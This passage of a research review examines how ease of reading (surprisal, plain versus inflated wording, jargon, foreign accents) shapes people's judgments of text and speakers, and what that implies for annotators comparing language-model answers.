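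In eight English datasets, Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, found that people read a word more slowly if a model's prediction for it settled in later layers, even compared with words that had the same final surprisal. Including this measure improved predictions of reading time slightly, by an amount that varied between datasets. The final probability, which the equation for typicality bias uses, therefore leaves out some of what makes a word hard.

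Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object to researchers treating probabilities from different models as interchangeable. They argue that surprisal theory originally included specific assumptions about how people analyse sentences, and that researchers who simply search for the best-fitting model lose sight of them. To show that models differ, they compared three of them with people's completions of about 3,000 unfinished sentences. In one sentence, a confused man hears noises from above and inspects the "attic", the most likely completion.

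The best correlation between a model's probabilities and the proportion of people who gave each word was 0.45. Agreement was weaker for words that few people guessed, perhaps partly because there were too few guesses to measure their probability well. The three models also computed their predictions in quite different ways, though the final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92. The objection is therefore stronger against surprisal as an explanation of how people read than against its use as a rough measure. A researcher who only wants to rank texts has less reason to worry about how the models reach similar probabilities than about their modest match with people.

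### From single words to whole answers

Suppose two 150-word answers use equally common words, but one has an extra bit of surprisal per word. At 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit, the harder answer takes 0.3 to 0.6 seconds longer on a first reading of about half a minute. Effects on later words and rereading would add to this, but annotators might still not notice the difference.

One bit per word is also a large gap. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, used 30 Guardian articles that language teachers had rewritten in simpler English. The rewriting lowered average surprisal by only about a quarter of a bit per word, from 5.01 to 4.77. At the usual rate, that should save at most 1 millisecond per word, but native readers spent 12 milliseconds less on each word of the simpler versions, and non-native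 readers spent 32 milliseconds less. These times include rereading, unlike gaze duration, and the simpler texts also had shorter and more common words. Lower surprisal therefore directly explains only a small part of the reading time that simplification saves.

It can nonetheless indicate where readers benefit most. The same team recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, who each read some paragraphs in the original and others in the simpler version. For every paragraph and sentence, the researchers compared the change in reading ease with the change in various scores. They tested 20 readability methods, including traditional school-grade formulas, commercial systems and large language models asked to assign a grade level. Most predicted the change in reading ease poorly. Average surprisal tended to predict it best, ahead of word length and word frequency.

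This design is closer to an annotator's task than most reading research is, because it compares two wordings of the same content. It also reduced the problem with larger models. Across 32 models with up to 13 billion parameters, those that predicted text better matched reading ease clearly less well when the researchers compared unrelated passages. The disadvantage was much smaller for two versions of the same passage, presumably because knowledge of the topic affects both versions alike.

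A large base model's log-probability is a usable but imperfect proxy for how easily people read a text. When two answers make the same points in prose of similar complexity, the more probable one will tend to be easier to read. The proxy is less reliable when one answer contains specialist terms or tangled sentences, or when the answers differ in content, as the pairs annotators compare usually do. Some base models are also far larger than any that Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested.

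A text can be easier to read without being better understood. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite several studies in which native speakers read simplified texts much more easily but scored about the same on comprehension questions. An annotator who rewards the smoother answer may therefore be rewarding a gain in understanding that other readers would hardly get. But these texts were news articles that most adults can follow in either version, and simpler wording could matter more in an explanation of tax law.

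### Surprisal and people's ratings

Reading times show how quickly people process words, but fast processing does not always feel easy. Shain and colleagues describe the relationship between difficulty measured during reading and judgments made afterwards as "poorly understood". One of the readability methods in the eye-tracking study was a formula trained on such judgments. Its developers had asked people which of two texts was easier to understand, and used the Bradley-Terry model to turn those choices into scores. The formula did poorly at predicting eye movements. Perhaps people judge ease by something other than how smoothly they read, or perhaps the formula did not capture their judgments well.

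Surprisal is more closely related to ratings of how natural a sentence sounds. Earlier work found that a score based on a sentence's log-probability, adjusted for how common its words are, correlates well with people's ratings of its fluency, but these raters judged fluency in the language-technology sense, not how easy the sentence was to process.

People do not always judge more probable text to be better. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose that people prefer text whose surprisal is close to the average for its kind, because text with much more is hard to process and text with much less is boring. To test this, they had language models write stories and news summaries using several methods, some favouring the most probable wording and others picking words more randomly. Five people rated each text, judging stories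 for fluency and naturalness and summaries for quality and accuracy.

The best-rated stories had a total surprisal close to the model's average, as did stories written by people. The worst-rated ones tended to have much lower surprisal, meaning the model assigned them unusually high probability. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell. This conflicts with the equation for typicality bias, which has no such peak.

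The conflict may be smaller than it looks. When older models choose the most probable wording, they often produce dull, generic text, and in translation the most probable output is often an empty string. Raters may have marked the text down for these faults, which have little to do with how easy it is to read. Annotators who compare two competent chatbot answers may rarely see text that extreme, so their choices could fall in the range where ratings still rise with probability. Testing this would require surprisal, reading times, ratings of felt ease and ratings of helpfulness for the same pairs of answers, and no published study seems to have collected all four.

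## Plain and complex wording and the writer's perceived intelligence

Wording can affect what readers think of the writer as well as the text, and many writers use long words hoping to impress. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2005) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Nearly two-thirds said they had used a thesaurus to do this.

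The students had some reason to expect this to work. Vocabulary size correlates with intelligence, and in earlier research, students who used more long words in class assignments got better exam grades. Readers who assume that a writer is being as plain as possible may also conclude that a difficult text contains difficult ideas. Fluency research suggests the opposite, because long words make a text harder to process and readers may hold that against the writer. Oppenheimer's five experiments on the question used passages of prose, so they are more relevant to annotators than experiments with circles or single statements.

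### Five experiments with Stanford students

In the first experiment, 71 students each read an excerpt from one of six personal statements for graduate study in English. Some read the original. Others read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every third noun, verb and adjective, or all of them, with the longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which gave a score between −7 (confident rejection) and 7 (confident acceptance). The average score was 0.67 for the original, −0.17 for the partly altered version and −2.1 for the fully altered one.

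Words from a thesaurus often don't quite fit, and marking a writer down for misused words is not a bias. Oppenheimer therefore compared two published translations of the same paragraph by Descartes, whose wording he had not produced himself. Among 39 students, those who read the simpler translation rated the author as more intelligent, both when they knew it was Descartes (6.5 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale) and when they thought the author was anonymous (4.7 against 4.0).

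The simpler translation may just have been the better one. In the next experiment, Oppenheimer replaced words of nine or more letters in a sociology dissertation abstract with short synonyms. The 85 students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original. If mechanical substitution is what spoils a text, the simplified version should have scored lower.

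The last two experiments changed the print and kept the words the same. In one, 51 students read an essay in either an ornate italic font or Times New Roman. They rated its author's intelligence at 4.04 in the italic font and 4.50 in Times New Roman. In the other, 27 students read an essay from either a normal printer or one that was low on toner, and the effect reversed. Students with the faint, streaky copy rated the author's intelligence at 5.0, compared with 4.0 for the clean copy. They also gave a higher average admission score, 2.0 compared with −1.8.

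Oppenheimer explains the reversal as discounting, in which readers blamed the toner for the difficulty and overcorrected. But the students in the font experiment could also have blamed an irrelevant cause, since the instructions were in the same font and the five students he interviewed afterwards all attributed the font to the experimenter. He suggests that people discount a cause only if it is obvious enough. Without a separate measure of obviousness, however, that idea could explain either result.

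### Checking the statistics

Oppenheimer reports all the results below as significant, meaning a p-value under 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording or print had no effect. The last column gives p-values recalculated from his test statistics, counting differences in either direction (a two-sided test).

| Experiment | Easier version | Harder version | Test statistic | Two-sided p |
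|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission essays (71 students) | 0.67 | −2.1 | F(2, 70) = 2.46 | 0.09 |
| Descartes (39) | 6.5 and 4.7 | 5.6 and 4.0 | F(1, 39) = 3.65 | 0.06 |
| Dissertation abstract (85) | 4.80 | 4.26 | t(83) = 1.988 | 0.05 |
| Font (51) | 4.50 | 4.04 | t(49) = 1.69 | 0.10 |
| Toner, admission score (27) | −1.8 | 2.0 | t(25) = 2.15 | 0.04 |
| Toner, intelligence (27) | 4.0 | 5.0 | t(25) = 2.72 | 0.01 |

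None of the four results in favour of ease has a two-sided p-value under 0.05, although the dissertation result narrowly misses. Most fall below 0.05 only with a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value. Oppenheimer mentions using such a test only for the font experiment. A one-sided test is hard to justify for any of the four, since he himself gives good reasons why long words might impress readers. It can't be used for the admission essays, because a comparison of three groups has no single direction. However, the more inflated an essay in that experiment was, the lower its score tended to be (r = −0.24), and the two-sided p-value for this trend is about 0.04.

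Among the main comparisons, only the toner results are significant in a two-sided test, and they show the opposite of the effect in the paper's title.

Four results in the same direction are still better evidence than one. Together, they would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising if ease had no effect, provided that Oppenheimer ran no other experiments or analyses. But all four p-values fall between 0.05 and 0.10, which is odd. Whatever the true size of an effect, a single experiment has at most about a 1 in 8 chance of landing in that range, so the chance of all four doing so is at most about 1 in 4,000. This calculation is rough because the range was chosen after the results were known. Such clusters can arise when researchers leave out weaker results or look at the data to decide when to stop collecting it. In the dissertation experiment, Oppenheimer tested 35 students in a lab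 session and recruited another 50 outside dining halls, but he didn't explain why there were two batches.

There is even less evidence that difficulty of reading was the cause. Oppenheimer tested whether complex wording lowered the ratings by making the text harder to understand, and found a significant effect of this kind only for the admission essays. In the dissertation experiment, controlling for rated difficulty barely changed the correlation between complexity and perceived intelligence (from −0.21 to −0.20). Students rated the difficulty after judging the author, so a low opinion of the author could have influenced that rating.

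Oppenheimer's data suggest that Stanford students probably thought less of writers who used needlessly long words, which is a weaker conclusion than his claim that the effect is "extremely robust". Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of any of the five experiments, so stronger evidence has to come from later studies with other designs.

### Simple headlines and simple science

In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) used headline tests from the *Washington Post* and Upworthy, a site for uplifting stories. Each test showed different visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded how many clicked. The researchers scored each headline for simplicity, using features such as how common its words were and how informal its style was. In about 7,200 tests at the *Post*, they compared the simplest headline for each story with the most complex.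 The difference in simplicity correlated with the difference in click rates at r = 0.055. In 22,664 tests at Upworthy, the correlation was 0.022.

Simplicity therefore accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in clicks at one site and 0.05% at the other. An effect this small can still matter to a large newspaper. Shulman and colleagues calculate that raising the click rate from 2.0% to 2.1% would bring the *Post* over 200,000 more readers. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for content, but the editors did not vary only simplicity, so other differences between the headlines may explain part of it. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, had predicted instead that more readable headlines would do worse, because less readable text may give more information. They had found no significant effect in pilot data.

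Shulman and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which 524 people chose one of ten headlines to read. When the target headlines had simple wording, 69% of people picked one of them, compared with 44% when the targets had complex wording. People also recognised phrases from the simple headlines better afterwards (d = 0.55). The researchers then gave the same task to 249 professional writers, about half of them current or former journalists, and found no significant difference in choice or memory. Practised readers may be less influenced by how easy a headline is to read, although these writers had signed up for a webinar on effective writing and may have been unusually careful.

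Markowitz (2024), in *From Complexity to Clarity*, measured readers' opinions of the author directly, whereas clicks only show what people want to read. The science journal PNAS asks researchers for a short summary of each paper for non-specialists. Markowitz had the language model GPT-4 write such summaries from the papers' abstracts. Common words made up 75.5% of the text in GPT-4's summaries and 69.8% in the researchers'. In one experiment, 274 people read summaries of three papers, each written by either GPT-4 or the researchers, and used seven-point scales to rate the scientist who had supposedly written each one.

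People rated the simple summaries 1.47 points higher for clarity. They rated their authors 0.25 points higher for credibility and 0.28 points higher for trustworthiness, but 0.15 points lower for intelligence. A second experiment, with 250 people and 20 pairs of summaries instead of five, again found a gain in clarity (1.09 points) and a loss in perceived intelligence (0.17 points). The gains in credibility and trustworthiness shrank to less than 0.1 points and were no longer significant.

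The loss in perceived intelligence is small, but it appeared in both experiments and is statistically stronger than Oppenheimer's opposite effect. The two findings may be compatible. Oppenheimer's long words were unnecessary, whereas the scientists writing in PNAS were describing technical work, and readers may have taken technical language as a sign of expertise. GPT-4's summaries may also have differed in content, so wording may not be the only cause. Participants were told to judge "based on how the summary is written", which probably drew more attention to style than ordinary reading does.

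People who read the simple summaries also understood the science better by one measure. Two language models, which had no information about which version each person had read, graded their accounts of the research as more accurate. They did not do significantly better on a multiple-choice question. People could therefore prefer the simpler text partly because it helps them understand the science.

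### Jargon in explanations

Technical terms can make an explanation seem better even to readers who don't understand them. Some earlier studies found that jargon makes explanations more satisfying, while others found that it makes them harder to follow. Cruz and Lombrozo tried to reconcile these findings in nine experiments with 6,698 people, published in 2025 as *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*.

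They began with explanations at three levels of completeness. A circular explanation only restates what it is supposed to explain. For instance, one explanation of why scented candles cause bladder cancer was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to cancer. A partial explanation gave some of the mechanism, and a complete one gave every main step. Each explanation also had two versions with jargon. One added technical terms, such as "base excision repair", to the plain text, and the other replaced some of the plain words with them. About 730 people rated each type of explanation on seven-point scales. The table shows how much jargon changed the ratings.

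| Explanation | Satisfaction: jargon added | Satisfaction: jargon substituted | Comprehensibility: jargon added | Comprehensibility: jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and people still found them less satisfying than complete explanations. Replacing plain words with jargon in a better explanation made it less satisfying.

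Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. In a further experiment, people reported fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and this accounted for much of the gain in satisfaction. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" had a similar effect, including in mock social media posts, so readers did not need to learn anything from the terms. Jargon also made the source seem more expert, but it did this for complete explanations too, so perceived expertise alone can't explain why only circular explanations became more satisfying.

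The advantage of jargon in circular explanations fell by roughly half after people answered a question about the mechanism or tried to explain it themselves. Cruz and Lombrozo add that being impressed by jargon is not necessarily irrational, because a reader can reasonably assume that an unfamiliar term means something to specialists.

These results count against the premise that people judge text to be better when it is easier to understand. When an explanation is poor, readers can be more satisfied with a version that is harder to understand.

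### One paragraph in two wordings

Here is a plain explanation of why onions make people cry:

> Cutting an onion breaks open its cells. Substances that the cells kept apart then mix and make a gas. The gas drifts up and stings your eyes, and tears wash it away.

And here is the same explanation in inflated wording:

> Sectioning an onion occasions the rupture of its cells. Substances theretofore segregated thereupon commingle and engender a gas. The gas ascends and irritates the ocular region, whereupon lachrymation effects its removal.

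The second version contains no extra information. The accounts of why people take ease for quality make different predictions about which version readers will rate higher:

| Account | Clarity | Trust in the writer | Writer's intelligence | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease is pleasant | Plain | Plain | Plain | Plain |
| Ease is a neutral feeling that people misattribute | Plain | Plain | Plain | Plain |
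| Reader believes that clear writing shows understanding | Plain | Plain | Plain | Plain or equal |
| Reader believes that hard writing shows learning | Plain | No clear prediction | Inflated | Inflated |
| Ease is evidence | Plain | Depends on experience | Depends on experience | Equal, if the reader follows both |

All the accounts lead to the same prediction about clarity, because judging how clear a text is comes close to judging how easy it was to read. If ease is pleasant, that pleasure should raise every favourable judgment a little. A neutral feeling of ease should do the same, but it could also make the plain writer seem more shallow to readers asked about shallowness.

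A reader can believe both that clear writers are honest and that difficult writers are clever, and so trust the clear writer more but think the difficult one more intelligent. If readers treat ease of reading as evidence about the writer, their judgment depends on what they have read before. A teacher whose best students use the longest words may take "lachrymation" as a sign of intelligence, but less so after noticing that it only means crying.

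In Markowitz's results, easier text raised trust but lowered the writer's perceived intelligence. A general good feeling from easy reading should not have done both, so explanations based on beliefs or evidence fit better. Oppenheimer's results suggest that educated readers would think the writer of the plain onion paragraph more intelligent, because they can see that the long words in the other version serve no purpose. None of these studies measured how deep readers found a text. The closest evidence is the satisfaction ratings that Cruz and Lombrozo collected, which suggest that inflated wording would help little here, because the plain version already gives the main steps.

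### When complex wording raises esteem

Complex wording is most likely to impress readers who can't check the content. Deena Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings, and non-experts found the explanations more satisfying, as *Idea Technology and Ideology* recounts. In one of these studies, people compared a good explanation with a bad one. They generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Any mention of the brain was enough, even without technical terms. Similarly, an annotator comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject may prefer the weaker one because it sounds more scientific.

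Readers' expectations of a source also affect how they judge difficult text. Galak and Nelson (2011), in *The virtues of opaque prose*, made text harder to process through its font and readers' facial expressions. Readers judged the difficult text to be of higher quality when they thought its source aimed to inform rather than entertain. Writers seem to have similar expectations. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *Even laypeople use legalese*, asked ordinary people to write official laws and found that they used more convoluted language than for unofficial texts with equally complex content. The convoluted wording may serve to signal authority.

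Complex language can also be a sign of sound research. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* examined 299 attempts to repeat published studies and found that the original papers whose findings were replicated tended to use more detailed and complex language than those whose findings were not. Readers who trust a detailed, technical report over a breezy one may therefore be using a reasonable cue. Similarly, teachers have some reason to notice vocabulary, since the use of long words correlates with exam grades.

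Experts might also prefer complex wording because, as Oppenheimer suggests, they process jargon easily and may take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider. They can also notice what a simpler version leaves out. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, a language model rewrote Korean consent forms in shorter sentences with fewer difficult words. The forms became more readable, but experts rated the descriptions of risk and the overall impression lower. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, patients gave ChatGPT's simplified reports higher ratings on nearly every question. Patients can easily tell that a report has become clearer, but they are less likely to know that it has lost something important. The two studies used different documents, so they are not a clean comparison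 of experts and patients.

Expertise doesn't reliably make people prefer complexity or protect them from being swayed by it. The attorneys who read contracts in both legalese and plain English preferred plain English, although Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* calls the study's design flawed and its conclusions misleading. In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, experts were no better than non-experts at telling good explanations from bad ones. This may be because experts overestimate how well they understand their own field, and so check explanations less carefully than they could.

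## Accents, non-native language and credibility

Foreign-accented speech takes more effort to follow, even for listeners who understand all of it. If people take ease as a sign of truth, they should believe a sentence less when someone says it with a foreign accent. Changing the accent keeps the words the same, so it is a cleaner test of whether difficulty lowers belief than rewording a text, which can also change what the text says.

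Listeners might find a statement less believable in a foreign accent because the accent makes it harder to process. They might also believe it less because they distrust foreigners. In most conversations the two explanations predict the same thing, so researchers have had to design experiments that separate them.

### Speakers as messengers

Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, played 45 trivia statements, such as "Ants don't sleep", to listeners whose native language was American English. Three native speakers, three speakers with a mild foreign accent and three with a heavy one recorded the statements. Listeners heard 15 statements in each kind of voice and rated each statement by marking a 14-centimetre line that ran from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The pairing of voices and statements varied between listeners, so no accent got the more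 plausible statements.

The experimenter told listeners that she had supplied the statements and that the speakers were only reading them aloud. Each listener then recorded five statements, supposedly for later participants, and learned only afterwards which were true. Listeners therefore knew from experience that a speaker's own knowledge had no bearing on whether a statement was true. Even someone who thinks foreigners are ignorant or dishonest has no reason to doubt a statement that a native speaker wrote, so any remaining distrust should come from the difficulty of processing the accented speech.

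In a second experiment, the researchers told new listeners that the study was about whether difficulty understanding speech affects belief. These listeners also rated how hard each speaker was to understand. The table gives the average truth ratings in centimetres.

| Accent | Purpose hidden (28 listeners) | Purpose explained (27 listeners) |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 7.59 | 7.47 |
| Mild | 6.95 | 7.52 |
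| Heavy | 6.84 | 6.90 |

When listeners did not know the study's purpose, either accent lowered the ratings by about 5% of the line. Listeners who knew it rated mildly accented statements as highly as native ones, but rated heavily accented statements lower. Lev-Ari and Keysar conclude that people tried to correct for difficulty and succeeded only when it was slight, which would be partial discounting. However, the experiments' procedures differed too much for a direct comparison, and they used only three speakers for each accent level.

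Lev-Ari and Keysar also report that knowing the answer did not protect listeners from the effect. But listeners claimed to know the answer for only 6.1% of the statements, or about 77 judgments in the first experiment, which is too few to show much about the role of knowledge.

Another weakness of the messenger design is that listeners may have applied a stereotype even though the instructions removed any good reason to do so. Lorenzoni, Pagliarini and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatic and knowledge range lenience towards foreigners*, point out that people automatically classify a speaker as foreign when they hear an accent.

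### Repetitions with other listeners

Most later experiments did not find the effect. In *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, Souza and Markman (2013) used nearly the same method with 65 students in Texas, who heard statements from native, Brazilian and Korean speakers. Truth ratings did not differ reliably (p = 0.83). The researchers had checked that the foreign speakers sounded accented, but not that they were hard to understand. They checked this in a further experiment, in which 60 students heard product reviews and estimated each product's price. Other listeners had rated the accented reviews as harder to follow (3.54 against 1.05 on a seven-point scale). Whether a review was positive or negative had a large effect on the price estimates, but accent had no reliable effect.

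An online survey of 377 people in French- and German-speaking Switzerland also found no effect of accent on truth ratings, although participants held stereotypes about which language groups were credible. Wetzel, Zufferey and Gygax (2021) found no effect for statements in French. Other teams have reported partial effects, so the results are mixed, though mostly null.

Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, suspected that people who hear both native and foreign speakers compare the two, so each of their 60 Italian listeners heard only one group. They used 20 native and 20 foreign speakers, far more than earlier studies, which reduces the influence of any one voice. On a six-point scale, belief in new statements averaged 3.58 for native voices and 3.50 for foreign ones, which was not a significant difference. Repetition raised belief about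 equally in both groups, by 0.59 and 0.65 points. With only about 30 listeners in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of accent.

The strongest result in favour of the fluency account came from an attempt to make an accent easier to understand through practice. If difficulty causes the distrust, such practice should reduce it. In *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers* (Grabka and Lev-Ari, 2021), 220 British listeners heard eight short stories, told either by native speakers or by speakers with a Polish accent. They all then rated 50 trivia statements, half in each accent, and finally wrote down some Polish-accented sentences as a test of comprehension.

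Practice listening to Polish-accented stories reduced the gap in belief between British-accented and Polish-accented statements by about a third. Among people who had heard native storytellers, belief ratings averaged 60 out of 100 for statements in a British accent and 38 for those in a Polish one. Among people who had heard Polish storytellers, the averages were 58 and 44. The second group also understood the Polish accent better, and this improvement statistically accounted for 90% of the effect of practice on belief. However, the comprehension test reused recordings from the Polish stories, so part of the improvement may have been memory for those recordings.

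In *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the original recordings and analysed data from 216 British listeners. All four conditions averaged between 53 and 55, and neither accent nor practice made a significant difference. The margin of error was at most about 5 points either way, so the result clearly rules out a gap of 22 points, but perhaps not one as small as the gap in 2010.

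Barlow and colleagues argue that their result is compatible with the fluency account. Both groups in their study already understood the accent well, with about 50 of 60 words correct, so practice did not improve comprehension. If the accent caused no difficulty, it should not have lowered belief. But the practised listeners in the original study scored about the same, 52 of 60, and still rated Polish-accented statements 14 points lower. Comprehension scores therefore can't explain why the two studies disagree. Barlow and colleagues mention other possible reasons, including differences in instructions and recruitment.

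Together, these experiments don't establish that an accent makes a statement less believable. If the effect exists, it is probably small and limited to certain settings.

### Difficulty or prejudice

The evidence that accents affect opinions of the speaker is much stronger. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) combined 139 effect sizes from hiring studies with 4,576 participants. People considered candidates with a standard accent more hireable (d = 0.47). The gap was wider for jobs that involve a lot of communication, as one would expect if difficulty understanding the speaker matters. But it did not depend significantly on how hard the candidates were to understand. It was larger for women than for men and for foreign accents than for regional ones, and it varied with the candidates' perceived social status. Prejudice explains these patterns better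 than difficulty does.

One way to separate the explanations is to change the difficulty while keeping the speaker the same. Dragojevic and Giles (2015), in *I don't like you because you're hard to understand*, played a story in a standard American or a Punjabi accent, with or without background noise. Noise led listeners to think less of the speaker, which prejudice alone would not explain. Souza and Markman added noise to a native speaker's trivia statements and found no effect on truth ratings in three small groups totalling 51 people. Difficulty may therefore lower opinions of a speaker without lowering belief in what the speaker says, although groups this small can't be conclusive.

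The opposite approach changes the speaker and keeps the difficulty the same. In a 2022 study by Lorenzoni and colleagues, Italians read statements attributed either to Claudia, who had moved from Rome, or to Svetlana, who had moved from Moldova. Because the statements were written, they were equally easy to process whichever woman they were attributed to. Readers found obscure facts slightly more sensible when they came from Svetlana (2.99 against 2.95 on a five-point scale), and in a further experiment readers also rated her statements as truer. The researchers suggest that people expect a foreigner to know things they don't know themselves.

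This result counts against a simple version of the prejudice account, in which a foreign identity always lowers belief. It might also explain some of the failed replications, since the two effects could cancel out if an accent makes speech harder to follow but also makes listeners more lenient. Attitudes may also outweigh difficulty in Truong and Weber's (2024) *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age on the credibility*. German listeners believed trivia statements more when children read them than when native adults did, even though children's speech is more variable and probably harder to process.

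Researchers often measure difficulty by asking listeners how hard a speaker was to understand, but prejudice can affect the answer. In *Comprehension under threat*, Shum, Tse and Wright (2026) analysed how 691 students in Hong Kong rated speakers who all read the same passage. Students who felt more threatened by people from mainland China rated mainland speakers of Cantonese as harder to understand and less competent. A correlation between reported difficulty and a poor opinion of the speaker therefore doesn't show that the difficulty came first.

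In *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency*, Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich (2026) reanalysed ratings from 192 listeners and found that the link between ease of understanding and employability depended on what listeners believed about people with accents. These beliefs seem to work much like naive theories.

An annotator who calls a response "hard to follow" may likewise have found it hard to read, or may dislike it for another reason, such as the opinions it expresses. Reading times would be better evidence of effort than the annotator's own rating.

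### Non-native writing and unfamiliar names

Errors and unusual phrasing can mark a writer as non-native, much as an accent can mark a speaker. In 2020, Stephen Politzer-Ahles and colleagues asked scholars to rate the scientific quality of research abstracts. Each abstract had two versions with the same scientific content, one in standard academic English and one in non-standard but comprehensible English. The scholars tended to rate the non-standard versions lower, though the researchers describe their evidence as preliminary.

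Language errors may lower a text's rating even when they don't make it harder to read. "These informations" takes hardly any longer to read than "this information", but it may lead readers to think that the writer was careless or learned English late. To show that reading effort causes the lower rating, an experiment would need to compare errors that slow readers down with equally noticeable errors that don't.

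Readers may also forgive odd wording when they know the writer is foreign. Lorenzoni and colleagues tested statements such as "Some frogs are amphibians", which is true but misleading because all frogs are. Readers found such statements slightly more acceptable from a foreign writer, Svetlana, than from a native one, Claudia (2.55 against 2.49). A language model's response normally has no foreign author, so annotators would probably judge its odd phrasing more strictly than a foreign writer's.

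Dialect and idiom are hard only for some readers. An Indian reader will easily understand "prepone" (to move to an earlier date), while an American may have to work it out. If ease of reading affects credibility, the Indian reader should find a sentence containing the word more credible than the American does. Prejudice against Indian English would produce much the same pattern, so researchers could not distinguish the two explanations this way unless they also measured readers' attitudes toward Indian English.

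Researchers can vary how easy a source's name is to pronounce without changing the claim. Eryn Newman and colleagues reported in 2014 that people were more likely to believe trivia claims attributed to someone whose name was easy to pronounce. Earlier work had linked hard-to-pronounce names to greater perceived risk. Such names may also seem more foreign, so, as with accents, some of the effect may come from foreignness rather than difficulty. Annotators usually compare responses without an author's name, so this effect could reach them only through names in the text, such as the names of quoted experts.

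### When the reader is not a native speaker

Many people judge English text in their second language, and they don't find the same text easy as native readers do. At the rates Gruteke Klein and colleagues measured, simpler wording would save a non-native reader about 5 seconds on a 150-word answer and a native reader about 2 seconds.

Simplification helped both groups, but other changes may help one and hinder the other. People generally recognise a second-language word faster if it resembles a word in their first language. A Spanish speaker who knows "extinguir" may find "extinguish the fire" easier than "put out the fire", because "put out" has several meanings that can't be worked out from "put" and "out". A native speaker will probably find "put out" at least as easy. A base model may well give "put out" the higher probability in everyday text, in which case the more typical wording would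 be harder for the Spanish speaker.

Some listening studies, though not all, have found a similar reversal, in which non-native listeners understand non-native speech better than native listeners do. Podlipský, Šimáčková and Petráž (2016), in *Is there an interlanguage speech credibility benefit?*, asked whether non-native listeners also find such speech more credible. According to Truong and Weber, native listeners in that study showed no bias against accented statements, and slower judgments were only mildly associated with lower credibility. However, each statement was spoken by only one speaker, so differences between statements could have hidden an effect of accent.

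None of these experiments involved choosing between a model's answers, so the implications for annotators are inferences. If ease of reading drives the preference for typical text, the weight α in Zhang and colleagues' equation should differ between native and non-native annotators. For non-native annotators, α should be larger when the more probable answer uses simpler words, because simpler words save them more effort, and smaller or even negative when that answer relies on idiom.

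Averaging over a mixed group would blur these differences. Suppose that 60% of annotators choose the more idiomatic of two equally useful answers 56 times in 100, and the other 40% choose it only 46 times. Together they choose it 52 times in 100, which describes neither group. A developer could check for such differences by estimating α separately for each group on the same pairs of answers. If α were equal across groups even for pairs that differ mainly in idiom, ease of reading would be a less likely cause.

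Non-native annotators may also interpret difficulty differently. A native speaker who struggles with a sentence will probably blame the writing, while someone reading in a second language might attribute some of the difficulty to their own English. They could therefore work harder to read a badly written answer and yet penalise it less.

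## Ease judged by comparison: relative fluency

Relative fluency is how easy something is to process compared with a standard, such as what the reader expected or how easy the neighbouring text was. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that it influences judgments more than absolute ease does. They compare it to lifting a barbell. Someone who expects a heavy barbell gives its weight little thought if it is heavy, but notices at once if it is a plastic dummy. Similarly, readers who expect English to be hard work may barely notice a difficult sentence that would annoy someone who expected no trouble.

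Wänke and Hansen give two reasons for this. People notice a change more readily than a steady level, and a change in ease may mean that something around them has changed and needs reassessing. An annotator who compares two responses can use each as a standard for the other. If their account is right, ease should influence such comparisons more than it influences ratings of single responses.

### The discrepancy account

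The idea comes from research on memory. People recognise a close friend easily but seldom get a feeling of familiarity when they do, whereas a shop assistant they half know can seem very familiar when seen on a bus. Whittlesea and Williams (1998), in *Why do strangers feel familiar, but friends don't?*, argued that this feeling arises when processing is easier than people expected.

Wänke and Hansen describe an experiment in which participants read a list of items aloud and said which ones they had already seen in the experiment. Some items were ordinary words, such as "bottle", some were nonwords, such as "tlamnic", and some looked like nonwords but sounded like real words, such as "phrawg" (frog). Participants wrongly "recognised" new items like "phrawg" more often than new ordinary words, even though they processed the ordinary words faster. Ease alone therefore can't explain why things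 feel familiar. The odd spelling led participants to expect difficulty, and when the item turned out to be easy to say, they took their surprise as a sign that they had seen it before.

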